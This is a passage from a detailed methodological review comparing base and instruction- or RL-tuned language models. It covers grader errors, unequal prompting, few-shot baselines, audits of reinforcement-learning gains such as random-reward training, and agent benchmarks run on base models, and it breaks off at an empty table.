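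Neither program is reliable. When the researchers checked some answers by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct 1/4 because the model wrote it with a command that prints the fraction at a larger size. Both programs rejected "C" where the answer key has "(C)". Such errors can favour either model, depending on which one writes answers the way the key does.

The size of the drop on altered problems also depends on the grader. The tuned Qwen3-14B scores 38 points lower on Math-Perturb Hard than on MATH-500 with the standard grader, but only 16 points lower with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues read such drops as evidence that the gains from instruction tuning are brittle. Harder problems lower almost any model's score, so the drops would support that conclusion only if base models dropped less on the same problems.

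### Medical results with repeated rows

On MedCalc, the base model leads in six of the eight pairs without demonstrations and in seven with one demonstration. But some of the printed scores are probably wrong. Without demonstrations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have the same scores, to two decimal places, in six of seven categories. Their overall scores are 61.89% and 62.08%. In every category, the Qwen3-8B base model's score without demonstrations also matches the Qwen3-0.6B base model's score with one.

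Different models are unlikely to produce such matches by chance. Someone probably copied rows by mistake, so none of these four sets of scores is reliable enough to support a conclusion. That includes the apparent losses of 16 and 17 points for Llama-3B and SmolLM-3B on this test when given a worked example.

The other four pairs have no repeated rows of this kind. Without demonstrations, the base model leads by 6 to 10 points in three of them and trails by 3 in the DeepSeek pair. With one demonstration, it leads in all four, by 3 to 19 points. But the unequal sampling matters even more here than on GSM8K, because many clinical scores are small whole numbers. A model that guesses at random among ten values has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. This could explain why the smallest base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gets 93% of the diagnosis questions right while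 the tuned Kimi-K2 gets 68%.

### Two opposite results on recalling facts

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, found a clear advantage for instruction tuning. They wrote a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. A judge model checks each item, and the score combines precision P (the share of the model's items that are right) with recall R (the share of the correct items that it found):

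F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They gave base models five demonstrations and tested the tuned versions zero-shot, with and without reasoning ("thinking") before the answer. These are the F1 scores, in percent.

| Model | Base, five demonstrations | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 |

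Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran chose the unequal prompts deliberately, so that a base model's trouble with the format would not be mistaken for missing knowledge. They argue that the comparison therefore isolates the effect of the training stage, which isn't strictly true because the prompts differ too. But the demonstrations can't have taught the base models much, since five lists about other subjects don't contain the nominated songs. The base models also did worse despite the extra help, so that help can't explain the result.

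Other details may have lowered the base models' scores. Their prompts used a minimal chat template, which can make a base model perform much worse, and the scoring program counts only facts in the required list format. Missing lists explain little of the gap, though. The Gemma base model wrote no list in 13.9% of its answers, but even if those answers had scored as well as the rest, its score would only have risen from 9.1 to about 10.6.

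Extra items could matter more. The base models often mixed plain items with items that had sub-points (in 34% of answers for Qwen 3.5 9B). A base model that finished its list and then invented another question with its own list would make this error. If it got three of five items right and then added five irrelevant ones, its F1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. A stop string after the first answer would rule this out.

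Khalil and Mourad found the opposite with an earlier generation of Gemma. Besides their quick test on areas, they built complete systems for a competition in recalling facts, such as a country's neighbours or the city where someone died. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 68.4 out of 100, while the tuned version, using a system built for it, scored 56.8.

The base model's system used completion prompts with 4 to 12 demonstrations, drew 64 to 256 samples per question, and kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model's system did worse, though not for lack of effort. It used six examples, gave a different hint for each attempt, asked the model to verify every candidate answer, and then calibrated the results.

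The tuned model did better with the base model's system than with its own. When Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system with the tuned weights, it scored about 59.9, which is 8.5 points lower than with the base weights. This is the tuned model's best known score, 3 points above the one in the headline comparison. The same change of weights lowered the score by 8.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 1.6 for Mistral-Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

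Khalil and Mourad suggest that the heavily affected models lost facts during tuning. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of areas that the model got right at least once in 8 to 12 samples fell from 95% to 69%. This is weaker evidence of lost facts than it seems, because tuned models often give less varied answers and may retain a fact that no longer appears in a dozen samples.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and the loss from tuning clearly varies even within the Gemma family. Khalil and Mourad also combined many samples, while *ListQA* scores the text of a single answer, which gives more weight to a tidy format. Running the Gemma 4 pair through the completion system would help tell these explanations apart.

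### Weaker instruction tuning and few-shot learning

Base and instruction-tuned models score about the same when both are given the same demonstrations. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 pairs of models on 21 datasets, with 1 to 20 demonstrations depending on the dataset. The base model scored higher in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine, with overall averages of 59.4 for the base models and 59.1 for the tuned ones.

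Although base and tuned models tie overall, the tuned models do better in newer releases. The base model leads in all four Llama 2 and Llama 3 pairs, while the tuned model leads in all five pairs from Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Similarly, the base model leads for Mistral 7B v0.1 and the tuned model for v0.3. A conclusion drawn from 2023 models would therefore have been out of date a year later, perhaps because developers had become better at tuning models without harming their few-shot learning.

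İrsoy and colleagues then blended the two versions. If W_B are the base model's weights and W_I the tuned model's, the blend has the weights

W(λ) = (1 − λ) W_B + λ W_I,

so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the fully tuned one. They tried nine values of λ in steps of one eighth. Full tuning was never the best. In 17 of the 18 pairs some blend beat both originals, most often with λ around one half. For Llama-3 8B, the base model scored 59.4, the tuned model 58.3 and the even blend 61.9.

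Some of these gains may come from picking the best of nine blends on the test itself, since a few are under half a point. But the largest are too consistent to be luck, and no blend received any new training. Evidently the fully tuned weights don't give the best few-shot performance possible without further training, so a few-shot test can underestimate the tuned model too.

In every pair tested, the blend that was best at few-shot tasks was worse than the fully tuned model at ordinary requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, was between 0.9 percentage points (Llama-3.3 70B) and 16.6 percentage points (Llama-2 70B) lower.

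The prompts probably favoured the base models. All were plain text with no chat markers, so the tuned models had to work outside the format they were trained on. But İrsoy and colleagues often scored a dataset in several ways and kept each model's best result, which reduces the harm from any one unsuitable prompt.

### Base scores that predict tuned scores

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned base versions of Llama-2 and Mistral 7B themselves, on a selection of 37 language tasks. They then compared each tuned model, tested zero-shot, with its base model, which received correctly labelled demonstrations. The two sets of scores had a significant rank correlation across tasks, and they do not declare either kind of model better.

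The base version of Llama-2 13B scored close to chance without demonstrations, so a tester who used only that baseline would have credited instruction tuning with almost everything the tuned model could do. When the prompt included demonstrations, the base model could do much the same tasks as the tuned model. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tests, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not.

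Bigoulaeva and colleagues consider a direct comparison of the scores unfair to the base model, because a few demonstrations can't match the many thousands of examples the tuned model has seen, some from closely related tasks. The opposite complaint is that demonstrations give a base model too much help, and both complaints can be valid for the same experiment.

To test understanding separately from skill, the researchers also trained models to write their own demonstrations before answering, then gave those demonstrations to the base model. The base model did well enough that they concluded the tuned model had understood tasks it was not trained on.

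The correlation is weaker evidence for the paper's main conclusion, that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do. Some tasks are easier for almost any model, so the scores of two unrelated models would probably correlate too. Comparing the tuned Llama with the Mistral base model would show how much of the correlation comes from shared pretraining. The tuning was also light by current standards and involved no reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

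### The same three examples for every request

The idea that a good prompt can replace instruction tuning goes back at least to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Its method, URIAL, puts the same carefully written system prompt and three examples before every request, so the examples can show the base model how an assistant writes but can rarely supply the answer. The paper reports that the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B did better with URIAL than versions tuned on example answers, or on example answers and human preferences. It presents this as evidence that such tuning mostly changes style.

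The following year, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) re-examined this claim with access to a much stronger base model, GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before post-training.

Later results make it unlikely that a few examples still match professional post-training on open-ended requests. On the creative writing test in *PostTrainBench*, small base models with few-shot prompts scored about a tenth as high as the developers' tuned versions. The test did not use URIAL's prompt, but that prompt would have to raise the scores about tenfold to close the gap. URIAL's comparison also used careful prompt design only for the base models. URIAL remains a useful baseline for chat tests because it is hard to argue that three fixed examples teach a model the task.

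### Prompts that don't suit the tuned model

A tester who works hard on the base model's prompt can easily neglect the instruction-tuned model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* checked for this. Its test consists of 192 short stories. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and a model passes if it assigns "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In the matching story, David sees the move, so the correct answer is "fridge".

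The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4% in the completion format that all the models shared. After controlling for model size and amount of training data, whether a model was tuned did not significantly predict its accuracy. A follow-up test put the questions in each tuned model's own chat template, and the average rose to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain. The best tuned models did not improve, and the highest score, about 74%, still came from the original completion test. People scored about 83%, so the main conclusion that no model matched them still held.

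The effect on the gap between the two groups is larger in relative terms. The published averages imply that the 20 base models scored about 53%, so the tuned models' lead grows from 6 points to 9. This comparison is rough because the base group includes the older Pythia models, which have no tuned versions. The base models also were not retested with a better prompt, so the 9-point figure may be too high.

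Tuned models can be far more sensitive than this. On MedCalc, Munjal and colleagues also tried a prompt without "Let's think step by step". The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 38.0% without the phrase and 70.1% with it, so adding the phrase cut the base model's lead from 38 points to 6. The base models' scores are identical in both tables, so the researchers apparently ran them only once. A tester who had searched for the best base prompt but left this phrase out of the tuned model's prompt would have reported that instruction tuning greatly reduced accuracy.

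### Demonstrations for post-trained models

Whether demonstrations help a post-trained model seems to depend on what the model lacks. On GSM8K, eight demonstrations raised the scores of the five largest tuned models in Munjal and colleagues' tests by 26 to 33 points, probably by showing the answer format. On MedCalc, one worked example raised the scores of seven of the eight tuned models by up to 27 points and lowered Llama3-70B's score by 2. In Dogan and colleagues' image tests, however, the tuned models gained little from demonstrations or did slightly worse.

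There is less evidence on reasoning-tuned models. The clearest warning comes from a base model, Yandex's later checkpoint, which scored 12 points lower on LiveCodeBench when given a demonstration, possibly because the demonstration shortened its reasoning.

Khalil and Mourad included two reasoning-tuned models in their competition tests. With few-shot completion prompts, Magistral Small scored 57.8 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 51.0, each about 4 points below a related instruction-tuned model given the same kind of prompt. Khalil and Mourad didn't test either reasoning-tuned model zero-shot, so the gap may come from worse factual recall rather than from the demonstrations.

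The tuned Qwen3 models in Munjal and colleagues' tests can also reason at length, and one demonstration raised the 8B version's MedCalc score by 11 points and the 14B version's by 16. The paper's description of its settings doesn't mention whether reasoning mode was on. In *ListQA*, the models that reasoned before answering got no demonstrations. These results don't establish whether demonstrations hurt a reasoning-tuned model, so a tester should run it with and without them.

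### What each study gave the two sides

The last column lists the choice that probably helped the winner most or, where there was no winner, the choice most likely to have biased the result.

| Study | Base model's prompt | Tuned model's prompt | Winner | Most favourable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munjal and colleagues, GSM8K zero-shot | Question only, 20 different openings | Question with JSON instructions, 20 similar samples | Base, by about 20 points | Strict answer format for the tuned model only |
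| Munjal and colleagues, GSM8K 8-shot | Eight demonstrations, 20 different openings | Eight demonstrations, 20 similar samples | Tuned, by 0.5 points | Demonstrations that show the tuned model the answer format |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | Five demonstrations in a minimal chat template | Zero-shot instructions | Tuned, by 3 to 7 points | Chat template around the base model's prompt |
| Khalil and Mourad, Gemma 3 27B | Completion with 4 to 12 demonstrations, many samples | Chat with six examples, hints and verification | Base, by 11.6 points | A chat system that suited the tuned model less well than completion |
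| İrsoy and colleagues | 1 to 20 demonstrations in plain text | The same | Neither (nine pairs each) | No chat markers, which favours the base model |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Correctly labelled demonstrations | Zero-shot instructions | None named; the scores correlate | Tuning on related tasks, which favours the tuned model |
| *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* | System prompt and three fixed examples | Ordinary request | Base, for two strong models | Careful prompt design for the base model only |
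| *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* | Sentence to complete | The same, then a question in its own template | No significant difference in the shared format | A second, better-suited prompt for the tuned models only |

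## Re-examinations of gains claimed for reinforcement learning

A reader can sometimes check a claimed gain from post-training without running any model, by looking up the starting model's score in its developer's report or a standardised evaluation and subtracting it from the trained model's published score. If a paper reports a rise from 50% to 70% but other groups measured the starting model at 65%, the recomputed gain is 5 points instead of 20. Researchers have used this method to question some of the most surprising claims about reinforcement learning. The recomputed gain may be too small, however, because the two scores come from different evaluations and the trained model might also have scored higher in the one used for the starting model.

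### Seven papers with low baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting models' scores reported in seven widely shared papers with official or standardised scores for the same models. At least five of the papers claimed large improvements from very little information, such as a single training example or the model's own confidence in its answers. The reported starting scores were often far below the official or standardised ones, and several trained models did worse than the standard score of the model they started from. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the same gains without any training.

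Chandak and colleagues took the higher baselines from few-shot scores published by the Qwen developers and from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models zero-shot in one standard set-up. They concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a few-shot baseline isn't fully fair. But they argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least beat a few demonstrations, which require no training. That is a reasonable minimum, but the comparison can't show how large the gain is, because the trained model might also do better with demonstrations.

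Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit, traces most of the low baselines to the answer format or the sampling temperature. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, for example, the starting model often failed to follow the GSM8K answer format. When it could put its answer in a box instead, it beat the trained model. The complaint that very low temperatures depress a baseline doesn't hold for every model. In Karan and Du's tests, a lower temperature greatly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

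### Random rewards against two baselines

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of the seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with weaker ones. One version rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts. Another rewarded any answer in a box, and a third rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. In the most extreme version, a coin toss decided whether each response got a reward.

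All of these rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from a baseline of 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before reinforcement learning. The gains over each baseline, in percentage points, are listed below.

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
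| Correct answers to a single problem | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random responses | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the lower baseline, random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct rewards, so Shao and colleagues could say that random rewards nearly match correct ones. That share falls to 46% with the higher baseline. The two trained models differ by 7.7 points whichever baseline is used.

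The recomputed gains also depend on when training stopped. The scores in the table come from step 300. At step 150, the model with random rewards scored 65.0% and the one rewarded for boxes scored 71.4%. Their gains over 64.3% would then be 0.7 and 7.1 points, reversing the order at step 300. Each score on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points, too small to explain the changes of 6 and 8 points between the two steps. Lambert, a co-author, gives smaller gains in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, at 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

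### Would a better test help both models?

A commenter on the audit objected that the standard set-up might add about 15 points to every model's score, in which case the trained model's score would rise too and the original gain would remain. The commenter also found 49% believable, because the Qwen developers had reported only 55.4% with four demonstrations. The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, and that two other papers had reported scores within a point of 64% for the base model on MATH-500.

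On the main objection, they agreed that someone should ideally test all the models in one set-up, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They narrowed their point to say that if changing the inference settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning has improved reasoning. The commenter had first read the post as showing that the papers were probably wrong, but now took it to show that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions.

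An equal increase for both models is unlikely, because it would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86% and the one trained on correct answers at 93%. The Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9% in Hochlehnert's tests.

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts and reported in an appendix how often their program could extract an answer.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses with an extractable answer |
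|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Hochlehnert's prompt | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training study | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The baseline of 49.4% comes from the worst of the five prompts. With the placeholder text, the untrained model comes within 2 points of the model trained on random rewards. Formatting explains only part of the differences, since "Math Problem:" gave fewer extractable answers than the default instructions but more correct ones. The placeholder text's score of 68.8% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers report that other random prompts did not always help, so they may have picked one that happened to work well.

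They then trained the model with each prompt and tested it with the same one. Runs with Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at similar scores, although they started up to 14 points apart. A better prompt raised the baseline without raising the final score by the same amount, which supports the auditors. However, this experiment doesn't show how a model trained with one prompt would score with another.

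In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that papers using different prompts get different baselines, which makes their absolute scores hard to compare. The team maintains that its results hold across several prompts. This is compatible with the audit, because random rewards can still help, though less, when the starting score is higher. The post also links to released models, which remove the obstacle the auditors had described.

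### Released models in one set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues had already retested several other trained models whose weights were public. They used the same software and answer extraction for every model and tuned the sampling settings for each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its instruction-tuned version and three versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
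|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 17.3 | 29.0 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 34.9 | 39.3 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Official instruct model | 82.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning on correct answers added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, close to the recomputed gain of 14.2 for *Spurious Rewards*. Here both scores in each comparison come from the same set-up, so the commenter's objection doesn't apply. The gains on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, are about as large.

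Even these gains may be too high, because the base model has scored higher than 64.3%. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% by prompting it with the question alone. Against that baseline, the three models would gain 7.5 to 10.4 points, although this comparison again combines scores from two different tests.

The improvement nearly disappears on AIME 2025, where the three models score between 0.9 points below the base model and 2.0 points above it. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. Difficulty could also be part of the reason, since none of the five models solves more than 11% of the problems.

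Results were weaker for versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of these models, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks, including 8 points on each of the two AIME tests.

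### How much a score moves by itself

Such failures happen partly because small tests are very noisy. On a test with 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices during sampling. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds on the small tests. They call this a standard deviation, but the standard deviations in their final results for AIME 2024 are all below 9 points, so the larger figure may be the distance between the best and worst runs.

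Changing the temperature also moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from sampling, moved it by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds. Two widely used testing programs both gave 26.6% for one model, but 22.2% and 17.7% for another. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template.

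Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a small test. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 30 problems, because another 30 might suit one of the models better. They also recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model. As with prompts, the tester should tune them on questions outside the test.

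### What random rewards change

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any real improvement has to come from the model or the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues found that one source was the model's existing tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and predicted the output without being able to run the code. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of responses.

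If the untrained model had used code every time, with the accuracy it already had when using code, it would have scored 60.9% instead of 49.4%, which is more than half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The researchers tested this by making the untrained model start each response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose to 64.4%, an increase equal to 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence nearly halved the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which does better in ordinary language.

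Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule makes training on random rewards gradually favour whatever the model already does often. The rule stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by more than a set fraction, here 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule never restricts its increase. Without this asymmetry, the upward and downward adjustments from random rewards should cancel out over time. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though a few runs improved by chance.

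Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the option that the starting model preferred, while the older REINFORCE algorithm behaved as expected. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is.

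Memorised test answers are another possible source of the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards activates shortcuts to answers the model saw in pretraining. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a switch to code or a better answer format would produce the same pattern. Shao's results on newer problems fit memorisation somewhat better. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release. However, the gains would also disappear if the model's coding habit worked only on familiar kinds of problem.

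In June 2025, the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. The version that Shao and colleagues posted in February 2026 is more cautious, adding that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They now largely agree with their critics on this point.

### When the surprising results hold

Two studies from 2026 examined when weak rewards work. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims, including that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. They used pass@k scores to measure how well each starting model already suited a task. Many of the surprising results appeared only where that score was high. On harder tasks, the models learned little from the unusual methods, but ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

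A low baseline can therefore explain much of the success of random rewards, but not the gains from reinforcement learning in general. If training only fixed the output format or brought back a habit the model already had, the weaker methods should also have worked on the harder tasks, at least where the model had such a habit.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the training questions also affect the gains. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained with random rewards on 10,000 varied requests from real chat users, its score hardly changed on MATH and fell on AMC, a competition test. The two training sets differ in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety or a lack of repetition caused the difference.

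Training the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only 2 or 3 points. This result complicates the advice in the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* to include a run with spurious rewards as a control. For Qwen, subtracting such a control removes much of the gain that comes from amplifying behaviors the model already had. For OLMo 3, the control would score about 54 points below the starting model, so almost any training method would look excellent by comparison. The comparison should therefore still include the starting model with a good prompt.

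Clay's team also showed that rewarding intermediate steps can raise a model's success rate far more than rewarding only the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of its attempts. Training on that problem raised the rate to 10.2% with a reward for the right answer only, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five intermediate steps. The partial credit was based on a known solution, so it gave the model much of the method. The initial 3.9% is also about 5 of 128 attempts, so a pass@128 test would have counted the problem as solved before training.

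### Answers that the base model never finished

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (October 2026) looked at individual problems instead of average scores. One of the two base models was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had ten publicly released versions trained by reinforcement learning, including one from the *Spurious Rewards* team. For each of 1,532 competition problems, Duan sampled the base model 256 times and each trained version 64 times, then studied the 395 problems that the base model solved in between 1 and 25 of its 256 attempts.

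On many of these problems, part of the gain came from base-model responses that never reached a boxed final answer. Problems with more of these unfinished responses tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.26. Duan treats this as a formatting issue and excludes from the main analysis the 146 problems (37%) where more than a quarter of the base model's responses had no final answer. Some of these answers may instead be missing because the response reached the 3,072-token limit.

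For the remaining 249 problems, unfinished answers can explain only small gains. If a quarter of the responses were unfinished and would have been right as often as the finished ones, completing them all would raise the success rate by a third, from 9.8% to 13.0% for the easiest problems in the set.

The problems that improved were also much the same across training runs by different groups, and Duan estimates that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the runs' average gains. But gains on shared problems correlated at only 0.25 between the two starting models. Which problems improve therefore seems to depend mostly on the starting model. This fits the view that training brings out existing abilities, but a model might also learn the same new abilities in separate runs if those were the easiest for it to learn.

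### How far an audit can go

A recomputed gain is better read as one end of a range. For random rewards on MATH-500, the gain is 6.5 points if the better set-up doesn't improve the trained model's score, and 21.4 if it improves both models' scores equally. Shao's experiments with prompts suggest that the gain is towards the lower end. An audit can show that a paper lacked the evidence for its claim, but not that training added nothing. For correct rewards, tests of the released models showed clear gains that an audit alone could not have confirmed.

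Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and every response used to compute a reported score. With the responses, others could apply a different extraction rule or count unfinished answers, as Duan did, but they would need the model to try another prompt or temperature.

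## Tests on tool use and multi-step tasks

Most of the tests described so far require one answer per attempt, so a base model loses only one mark for a formatting error. In an agent test, the model writes an action, such as a shell command. A program runs the command and adds its output to the prompt, and the model then writes the next action. A task can take dozens of these steps, and the run may end early if the program can't read one of the actions, even if the model understood the task well.

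If a model writes a valid action with probability p at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that all n actions in a run are valid is

pⁿ.

If a model produces a valid action 95% of the time, only about 36% of 20-step runs contain no invalid action. If the testing program allows one retry after each invalid action, about 95% of runs get through all 20 steps, because two tries in a row fail only 0.25% of the time. A base model's score can therefore depend heavily on how the testing program handles errors.

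Demonstrations would show the model the right format, but demonstrations of agent runs are very long compared with a worked arithmetic problem, which needs perhaps 150 tokens. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) builds test questions from records of real runs, and its questions about the next step in repairing software contain 32,000 to 128,000 tokens each. A 32,000-token question with three demonstrations of the same length takes up 128,000 tokens.

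### GPT-4 before post-training

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including building a small web server, repairing faulty servers and answering difficult science questions. Its simplest agent program offered two tools, Bash and Python, and read the model's actions from ordinary text. For the base model, METR added a few-shot demonstration of an agent at work.

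GPT-4 base succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30±6% with the same program. The base score is low enough to suggest that many runs broke down before the model could submit an answer. GPQA questions make up a fifth of the total weight. If METR kept GPQA's four answer options, an agent that guessed on those questions and failed every other task would also score 5%.

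METR says it spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and that more work would probably narrow the gap. METR may also have widened the gap through its choice of tasks, because it included some kinds of task only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at them.

It still concluded that evaluators should tune models for instruction following and basic agent skills before testing them. OpenAI's post-training had added about 25 points. METR's later work on the tuned model, which included better tools and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step, added only 8 points, and that gain was not statistically significant. The advice holds up despite the weak base prompt, because the tuned model would still have scored twice as high in the same simple program if a better prompt had tripled the base model's score. However, 25 points is probably too high an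 estimate of how much ability post-training added.

### Base models as agents in 2026

In 2025, *APTBench* called it "not feasible" to run base models through whole agent tasks. A result in *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2026) seems to support this. Yu's team tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified without giving them an example of an agent run. Five solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6% of the tasks. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%. The team suspects that this model was more familiar with the format of agent runs, not better at programming.

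That same month, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the *APTBench* researchers, reported much better results in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They present the run to the base model as a document to continue. Each step has a Markdown heading for the model's thinking, then a command between XML tags. The first three steps come from an instruction-tuned model's run on the same task. If the base model repeats an action or submits without having edited anything, the program gives it a hint, and a second such failure ends the run. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

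| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent program | Same, within eight attempts | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands program | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | BrowseComp-Plus (research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
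| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

Scores on these tasks depend heavily on the format. On a sample of 100 SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33.0% with Markdown and XML but only 4.3% when the whole interaction had to be in JSON, which is stricter. MiMo-V2.5's score fell from 42.0% to 14.7%.

Removing the three opening steps lowered the two scores to 24.0% and 28.0%. Those steps show the model the format, but they can also show it where the relevant files are. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't give away the solution, and stopped at three because longer openings began to reveal parts of it. Using opening steps from a different task would show how much of the improvement comes from the format alone.

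Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only base model that both teams ran from start to finish. Without any opening steps, the two teams got similar results, 20.2% and 24.0%. Nobody has reported how the five models that scored zero would do with the more helpful prompt. Here are the results for different versions of the Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version and set-up | Study | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
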